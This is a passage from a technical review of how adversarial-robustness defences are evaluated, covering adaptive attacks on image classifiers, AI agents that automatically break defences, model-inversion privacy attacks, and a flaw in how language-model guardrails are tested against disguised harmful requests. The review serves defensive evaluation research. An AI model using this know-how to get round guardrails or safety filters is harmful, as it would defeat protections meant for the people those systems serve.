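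On ordinary adversarially trained networks, different attack objectives give fairly similar results. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% clean accuracy in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026). Its robust accuracy was 70.28% with cross-entropy, 68.23% with DLR and 67.29% with targeted DLR. A hybrid that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR reached 67.44% in about a seventh of the targeted attack's time. Reversing the order only reduced robust accuracy to 69.55%.

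A spread of about three points is useful for comparison. On the MMC defence, the gap between cross-entropy and targeted DLR was 89 points. When the results of well-configured attacks differ that much, an evaluator should find out why before reporting any figures.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the standard tool of RobustBench. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic convergence checks. Those checks adjust the step size within a run of fixed length, but they don't test whether a longer run would break more images. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

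### A defence that absorbs standard attacks

Dummy-class defences show how a network can do well against AutoAttack because the attack has the wrong objective. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* to reduce the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. They had found that up to 40% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 fooled networks regardless of which adversarial training method was used, and concluded that it was too strict to require the same output for such an image as for the clean original.

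DUCAT gives each class a dummy class, so a network for ten classes has twenty outputs. Training splits each image's target between the two, with most of the weight on the real class for clean images and on the dummy for adversarial ones. The other class in the pair becomes the second-best answer. When the network is in use, a separate step replaces any dummy label with its real class, so "dummy cat" counts as "cat".

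A standard attack tries to make any other output exceed the correct one, and the dummy partner is usually the easiest to raise. Let $K$ be the number of real classes, and let $y+K$ be the dummy partner of class $y$. An attack really succeeds only if

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Here is an example in which the correct class is cat, and dog has the largest logit outside the cat pair.

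| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Standard margin | Real margin | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Cat |
| Perturbation A | 3 | 6 | 2 | −3 | 4 | Cat |
| Perturbation B | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 | Dog |

A standard attacker tries to minimise the standard margin, which is the cat logit minus the largest other logit. That attacker therefore prefers A to B, even though only B works and A is further from a real mistake than the clean image was.

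Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, corrected this by attacking both outputs together. Their attack maximises

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde z, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde z, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

where $\tilde z$ is the logits divided by the gap between the two largest, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. The weight $\alpha$ shifts the effort towards whichever of the two outputs is higher. With $c = 2$, which was about the best setting for one of their networks, logits of 5 and 3 put 98% of the weight on the real class, while equal logits split it evenly. A very large $c$ turns this into a hard switch between the two outputs, and that made the attack weaker. A likely reason is that pushing down one of them lets the other rise.

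Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT combined with three adversarial training methods. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | PGD training | MART | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.81 | 80.65 | 89.51 |
| PGD | 62.71 | 57.81 | 63.80 |
| C&W | 73.03 | 58.23 | 74.90 |
| AutoAttack | 58.61 | 50.18 | 57.18 |
| DAWA | 32.01 | 40.65 | 34.04 |
| DAWA, multi-targeted | 29.52 | 39.83 | 31.32 |

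On the first network, DAWA did better in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. AutoAttack therefore did worse because it optimised the wrong quantity, not because the network's gradients were unusable or because it had too few steps.

The C&W attack was the weakest on all three networks, even though the C&W margin broke the error-correcting ensemble. On a network with dummy classes, the margin usually compares the correct class with its own dummy. An attack that worked against another defence can therefore do worse than plain PGD.

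An even simpler fix may be to merge each class with its dummy by taking the larger of the two logits, then run AutoAttack on the ten merged scores. The standard margin would then match the decision rule. Yu and colleagues apparently ran AutoAttack on the separate outputs, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from DAWA's weighting and how much from counting the dummy class correctly.

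The new figures also suggest that the dummy classes don't avoid the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The older adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The first DUCAT network has slightly higher clean accuracy but much lower robust accuracy. The architectures differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

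### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The dummy-class results support this conclusion for fixed tools. AutoAttack can set its step size automatically, but it can't detect that a defence has changed what counts as a mistake.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that breaks existing attacks into reusable techniques and searches for the strongest combination against a given defence. The tool partly rediscovered, and sometimes improved on, handcrafted attacks that weren't in its search space. But Yao and colleagues call this space "inherently incomplete" and expect that experts will still have to design new types of attack. The search also doesn't account for running time, so adding slow attacks can make it impractically long.

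Agents based on language models can read a defence's code and write a new objective for attacking it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this on 51 real implementations of defences from 46 papers and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return adversarial versions of the images within the perturbation budget. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

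In March 2025 the best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defences, or 21%. The benchmark's designers had divided the work into four stages, so they could see where it failed:

- It got 31 defences to run on an image and return class scores.
- It made 22 of these differentiable.
- It got a useful single gradient step from 13.
- It turned 11 of those into a successful many-step attack.

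When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it made up a gradient for a non-differentiable operation by summing the input pixels, which doesn't help find adversarial examples. The agents also struggled with old software, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Giving the agents a published attack on the defence didn't help much.

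The results improved quickly. In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published in July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences by itself, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching exercises. Much newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the 2025 figures are best treated as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

Work from 2026 on attacking language models suggests that agents have become considerably better at designing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised white-box attack algorithms, which outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that an automated adaptive attack succeeded against four of five defences that had held off fixed attacks. Language models are different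 targets from image classifiers, but the work of reading a defence, forming a hypothesis and testing a new objective is much the same.

The 2020 claim is therefore too strong today if it covers agents as well as fixed tools. When an agent breaks a defence, anyone can confirm it by running the defence on the agent's images and checking the labels. The benchmark's standard for a break is lenient, though. An attack that left Verma and Swami's 64-bit ensemble at 44% accuracy would have counted as a break, even though a better attack could reduce such an ensemble's accuracy to below 5%.

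An agent's failure to break a defence is no better evidence of robustness than any other failed attack. In one setting, the automated attack from AutoDojo barely improved on the original attacks, so *APEX* (2026) rightly leaves that result out of its adaptive tests instead of counting it as a sign of robustness.

### A checklist for code-based and clustering defences

1. Write down the complete rule that turns the network's output into a label, including any decoding, rejection or relabelling. Count an attack as successful only if that rule gives a wrong label.
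2. Use the margin between the correct codeword or centre and a wrong one as the objective, and target every wrong class in turn.
3. Remove any tanh, sigmoid or logarithm that flattens the gradient. Run the attack with and without it and keep the successes from both.
4. Raise the L∞ budget to 1. If accuracy doesn't reach zero, repair the attack before going on.
5. Compare the attack with FGSM, Square Attack and random sampling. If any of them does clearly better, look for masked gradients.
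6. Try several step sizes, with enough steps to cover at least twice the budget. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, then add random starts.
7. Attack the surviving images with a different kind of search, such as B&B or feature matching. Run AutoAttack on the final class scores as well.
8. Report the share of images that survive *every* attack, the computation used and the attacks that didn't work. Publish the weights together with the codebook or centres, so that others can try.

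## What informed attacks do to reported robustness

Most evaluations run several attacks, and the way they combine the results affects the figure they report. An image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. Let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if the defence still labels image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a s_a(x)$$

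Suppose attack A fools images 1 to 6 out of ten, and attack B fools images 4 to 10. Accuracy is 40% under A and 30% under B, but joint accuracy is 0% because B fools all four images that survive A. If B had fooled images 1 to 7 instead, accuracy under B would still be 30%, but images 8, 9 and 10 would survive both attacks, so joint accuracy would also be 30%. A reader therefore can't work out joint accuracy from the separate figures.

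Joint scoring matters most when the attacks search in different ways. On the ensemble-diversity defence, repeated PGD left 7% accuracy, and the B&B attack broke all the remaining images. On MMC with adversarial training, the strongest single attack in AutoAttack left 43.50% accuracy, and all four together left 43.48%. An evaluator can save time by running each new attack only on images that survived the previous ones, which gives the same joint score. Every attack has to target the same weights and stay within the same perturbation budget.

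Randomised defences need more care because they can mislabel an image by chance. Tramèr and colleagues found that a randomised generative classifier for MNIST mislabelled 5–10% of unaltered test images because of unlucky random draws. At a 10% error rate, submitting the same clean image 22 times has a 90% chance of producing at least one wrong label. An evaluator who runs an attack 22 times on each image and counts any wrong label as a success will therefore record success on about nine images in ten, even if the attack does nothing. Unless the threat model lets the attacker keep resubmitting, the evaluator should choose one altered image per original and measure how often it fools the defence under fresh random draws.

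### Before and after

The table collects results from the preceding sections. "Before" is the designers' published figure or the result of a standard attack, and "after" is the result of a better attack. Both are accuracies in per cent, except in the row for random codewords.

| Defence | Dataset | L∞ budget | Attacker knows | Attack goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Weights, codebook | Any wrong label | 57 | under 5 |
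| MMC | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Weights, centres | Any wrong label | 24 | under 0.5 |
| Prototype Conformity Loss | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Weights | Any wrong label | 32.32 | 0.28 |
| Ensemble diversity | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Weights | Any wrong label | 48.4 | 0 |
| EMPIR | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 before, 0.031 after | Weights | Any wrong label | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| DUCAT with PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Weights, dummy classes | Any wrong label | 58.61 | 29.52 |
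| ClusTR with QTRADES | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Weights, clustering loss | Any wrong label | 74.04 | 66.52 |
| LINAC | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Everything but the key | Any wrong label | 81.91 | 35.32 |
| AAA-sine | ImageNet | 0.05 | Scores, altering rule | Any wrong label | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| Random codewords (Saito and Roy) | CIFAR-10 | None | Weights, codebook | Chosen class | 36.8 (attack success) | 85.9 (attack success) |
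| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Weights | Any wrong label | 47.04 | 44.04 |

Figures are mostly comparable within a row but often not between rows. Budgets of 0.031 and 8/255 are practically the same, but the ensemble-diversity defence fell to 0% accuracy at a third of that budget. The EMPIR row understates how much the attack improved, because the earlier, weaker attack had the larger budget. Accuracy for AAA-sine starts from 100%, since Fu and colleagues attacked only images that the network had labelled correctly, whereas the CIFAR-10 rows start from clean accuracies of around 90%. The attack on Saito and Roy's codewords had to reach a chosen class but had no limit on how much it could change the image, so its success rate does not translate into robust accuracy at a given budget.

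The "before" column also mixes different kinds of figures. For MMC, 24% is the standard-attack result that Tramèr and colleagues started from, while Croce and Hein list 31.4% as the published figure. For LINAC, 81.91% comes from the weakest attack its designers tried, so nobody had claimed it as the defence's robustness.

All the accuracies in the "after" column are still upper bounds. Where both columns use the same budget, the earlier figure overstated robustness by at least the difference.

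Four of these rows come from the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested in 2020. They circumvented all thirteen using only existing techniques. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. The papers proposing these defences had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence.

### Collapse, partial loss and survival

A fall in accuracy under attack means little unless the evaluator also attacks the same network without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that, for most of the thirteen defences they tested, accuracy fell to the level of the undefended network under attack, which is not always zero.

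Mixup inference shows why a defence needs to be compared with the network it is added to. This defence blends the input with other images before classifying it and averages the results over several blends. Its designers reported about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their adaptive attack, at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%. The underlying network had already been trained with a form of adversarial training and kept 42.5% accuracy without the blending, so the blending added at most 1.4 points.

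When an attack searches for the smallest change that fools a network, the baseline for judging a defence is the size of the change needed to fool an undefended network. One defence based on Fourier transforms compresses each image to protect it against attackers who change only a few pixels. The attack on this defence needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

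ME-Net lost only part of its reported robustness. It deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. An attack that averaged gradients over the random deletions lowered its accuracy from 35% to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the classifier without the reconstruction step and still couldn't lower its accuracy below 10%, although it had never been trained on adversarial examples. Apparently, training on damaged images had made the classifier slightly robust, and the reconstruction step added little.

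Some defences that include adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone. ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gives the same architecture more than 40%. k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 50.0%, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%. The likely reason is that adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack that supplies its examples. If a defence's own mechanism stops that attack from finding strong adversarial examples, the network trains on weak ones and learns little from them.

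Adversarial training without such additions is the main example of a defence that holds up against informed attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network lost three points when Croce and Hein re-tested it, and later networks do far better. Bunzel gives averages for the models on all four RobustBench leaderboards as of July 2026. The last column is the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture.

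| Leaderboard | Models | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 8.52 |

A new CIFAR-10 defence that keeps 30% accuracy under an informed attack is well behind the average adversarially trained model, and further behind the best one, which keeps 75.28%. Adversarial training does lower clean accuracy, especially on CIFAR-100, so a defence that avoided this loss would be valuable even if it were somewhat less robust.

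These robustness figures come from AutoAttack, which nobody adapted to the individual models. This is probably a small problem for plain adversarial training, since such networks output ordinary class scores and there is no particular reason to expect training to make their gradients misleading. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, a separately designed attack, matches AutoAttack on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. This agreement is consistent with both attacks being close to the true value, but doesn't prove it. Figures for hybrids such as MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one and loses the least clean accuracy on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, warrant more caution.

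The baseline also has to be good. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls significantly as training continues. A designer who trains the baseline for too long can make a new defence look better without improving it.

### Does more knowledge always lower the score?

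*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defences against attackers who didn't have the weights. The attacker submits some of the training images to the defence and records the labels it returns. They train a substitute network on those labels, generate more images to label, and repeat. Finally, they make adversarial images to fool the substitute and try them on the real defence.

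One of the nine was a version of Verma and Swami's ensemble with 32-bit codewords. The table shows the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the ensemble and an undefended network still labelled correctly. The attack on the substitute was PGD with momentum.

| What the attacker has | Error-correcting ensemble | No defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the training images, and queries | 93.3 | 79.3 |
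| 25%, and queries | 41.4 | 59.7 |
| 50%, and queries | 28.1 | 42.6 |
| 75%, and queries | 22.9 | 39.2 |
| All of them, and queries | 22.9 | 25.9 |
| All of them, but no queries | 38.1 | 38.4 |

Giving the attacker more knowledge lowered the score here or left it unchanged, and it also reversed the conclusion. The code seemed to add 14 points of robustness against an attacker with 1% of the images, but the ensemble did 18 points worse than no defence against an attacker with 25%.

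The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, Mahmood and colleagues also attacked the substitute with FGSM. This attack was less effective when the attacker had more training images. The undefended network kept 10.8% accuracy when the attacker had a quarter of them and 23.4% when the attacker had all of them.

An attacker who has all the images can throw three-quarters of them away, and an attacker with the weights can answer every query on their own machine, so they can run any attack that works without the weights. The *best* attack available therefore can't get weaker as the attacker learns more. Mahmood and colleagues write that the usual rule in cryptology, that security against a white-box attacker implies security against a black-box one, doesn't always hold in machine learning. The rule does hold if each attacker uses the best attack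 available to them, but it can fail for individual attacks, because an evaluator can give an attacker the weights and then choose a method that uses them badly.

k-Winners-Take-All is a good illustration. Standard gradient attacks did worse against it than Square Attack, which ignores the weights. But when Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, the average showed the overall direction that the abrupt jumps in the network's scores had hidden. Accuracy fell to 0.16% even with adversarial training.

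A badly built adaptive attack can have the same problem. ME-Net's designers wrote two adaptive attacks, and both did significantly worse than PGD with a simple BPDA substitute. For mixup inference, the original adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which seldom works when the individual perturbations fail. Tramèr and colleagues instead accounted for the defence's blending of inputs in each gradient step. When an adaptive attack does no better than a standard one, the evaluator should suspect that the attack is weak before crediting the defence.

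Giving the attacker the weights can also greatly reduce a defence's measured robustness. The Odds are Odd is a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores shift suspiciously. It was one of only two defences that gave Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network more than 25 percentage points of extra protection, and it kept 57.8% accuracy against their strongest attacker. Detectors have an advantage in this test because the attacker, who lacks the weights, trains a substitute network and can't use rejected images to do so. Tramèr and colleagues, who had the weights, altered images so that each image's scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of a clean image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time and was never detected. The two studies may have used different perturbation budgets, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

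### Did the attackers pick weak defences?

Defences that withstand informed attacks rarely get an attack paper, so published results may overstate how much a typical defence's measured robustness drops under such attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues took some precautions against this. They considered only peer-reviewed defences from ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, and they wanted each to illustrate a different idea. If they expected two to fail the same way, they kept only one. They published the results for every defence they originally selected. They had expected asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains a separate detector for each class, to withstand their attacks, and its designers seemed to have done everything right. A multi-targeted attack still lowered the accuracy of its generative version from 55% to 37%.

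That is reasonable evidence against cherry-picking, but it doesn't make the thirteen defences a random sample. Even in a random sample, thirteen failures out of thirteen wouldn't show that all such defences fail. If a fifth of such defences were sound, a random sample of thirteen would still contain only failures about 5% of the time. The selection also favoured unusual mechanisms, which are probably more fragile than adversarial training.

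Of the 49 networks without randomness in Croce and Hein's broader survey, 36 lost ten points or less compared with the published figure, so the objection is largely right about the typical fall. However, the survey used AutoAttack, a standard attack rather than an adaptive one, so an adaptive attack may reduce the robustness of some of the 36 further. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the thirteen defences in the Tramèr study, and against two of them it succeeded only partially, while the adaptive attacks succeeded completely.

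Large falls in robustness are common enough when defences with new mechanisms are independently re-tested that the published figure for such a defence shouldn't count for much until somebody else has attacked it. The choice of which defences to re-test can't explain away the individual failures, because each one shows that the original evaluation missed adversarial examples within its own threat model.

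### The same problem outside image classification

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve language-model defences it tested. The original papers for most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

Privacy defences have a similar history. In a model inversion attack, someone with the weights of a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct recognisable faces of the people in its training data. The usual attack adjusts the input to an image generator until the network confidently recognises the generated face as a chosen person. The measure of the leak is the share of reconstructed faces that an independent classifier also recognises as the chosen person.

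Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, pointed out that researchers often test these defences with one attack at its published settings, even when the defence changes the gradients the attack follows. They made two simple changes to the attack, raising its learning rate tenfold and replacing its loss with either cross-entropy or a variant that gives the wrong classes slightly negative weights, which keeps the gradient from vanishing once the network is confident. These results are for a ResNet-152 network on FaceScrub, a dataset of celebrity faces. The last two columns show how many percentage points less each model leaked than the undefended one under the same kind of attack.

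| Model | Leak, standard attack (%) | Leak, best attack (%) | Benefit before | Benefit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3 | 96.9 | – | – |
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 27.7 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 45.9 | 67.2 | 51.0 |
| MID | 39.1 | 59.0 | 43.2 | 37.9 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 | 42.2 | 9.6 |

The leak from NegLS rose by a factor of 6.59, the largest increase in the study. But the undefended network also leaked more under the better attacks, and all four defences kept some of their benefit, with MID losing only a little. The effect also depends on the data. On CelebA, another collection of faces, the leak from NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Leakage rose for 25 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was a network that researchers had deliberately made less robust to adversarial examples, as an experiment and not as a practical defence.

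Smith and colleagues call their attacks adaptive, but they tried the same short list of changes on every model. An attack designed specifically for Trap-MID or TL-DMI might recover more, so the remaining benefits in the table are probably too high.

They also found an error unrelated to the attack's strength. They re-evaluated the reconstructions from the standard attack with a second classifier, this one adversarially trained. The measured leak rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for one adversarially trained target and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended network. The reconstructed faces were identical in both tests, so the difference came entirely from the classifier used to evaluate them.

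Another measurement error affects tests of guardrails, which are separate programs that check requests to a language model and block the harmful ones. The model may also refuse a harmful request itself, but a typical results table credits all the refusals to the guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) identified this error in *0%, 45%, or 99%* and counted the guardrail's blocks separately from the model's refusals, which is easy because a blocked request produces a fixed message and never reaches the model.

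One guardrail was tested on disguised requests under two evaluation rules. When it received the requests as the attacker sent them, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41–45% of refusals. When the evaluation software instead gave it the original benchmark requests, without the disguise, it blocked 98 out of 100 and accounted for 99% of refusals. Attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%. A real guardrail would never receive the undisguised request, so the second result describes a system that can't exist.

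The same mistake had also inflated the results for a second defence, which re-checks the model's answers. Once the mistake was corrected, this defence's largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3 and was no longer statistically significant. The size of the error depended on where the undisguised text entered the defence. A third defence, which takes a majority vote over several answers, showed no inflation.

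A stronger attack wouldn't have exposed this flaw, because the evaluation software removes the disguise from a request before passing it to the guardrail. A better disguise therefore doesn't change what the guardrail blocks. The equivalent in image classification would be giving a denoising defence the clean original image.

The mistake is also easy to make because the reference software that Zhang, Guan and colleagues examined stores only one version of each prompt, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark contains. They found the same gap in four other released evaluation programs and in the benchmark itself. An evaluator can catch the mistake by logging the exact input to every component and checking that the deployed system would have the same information.
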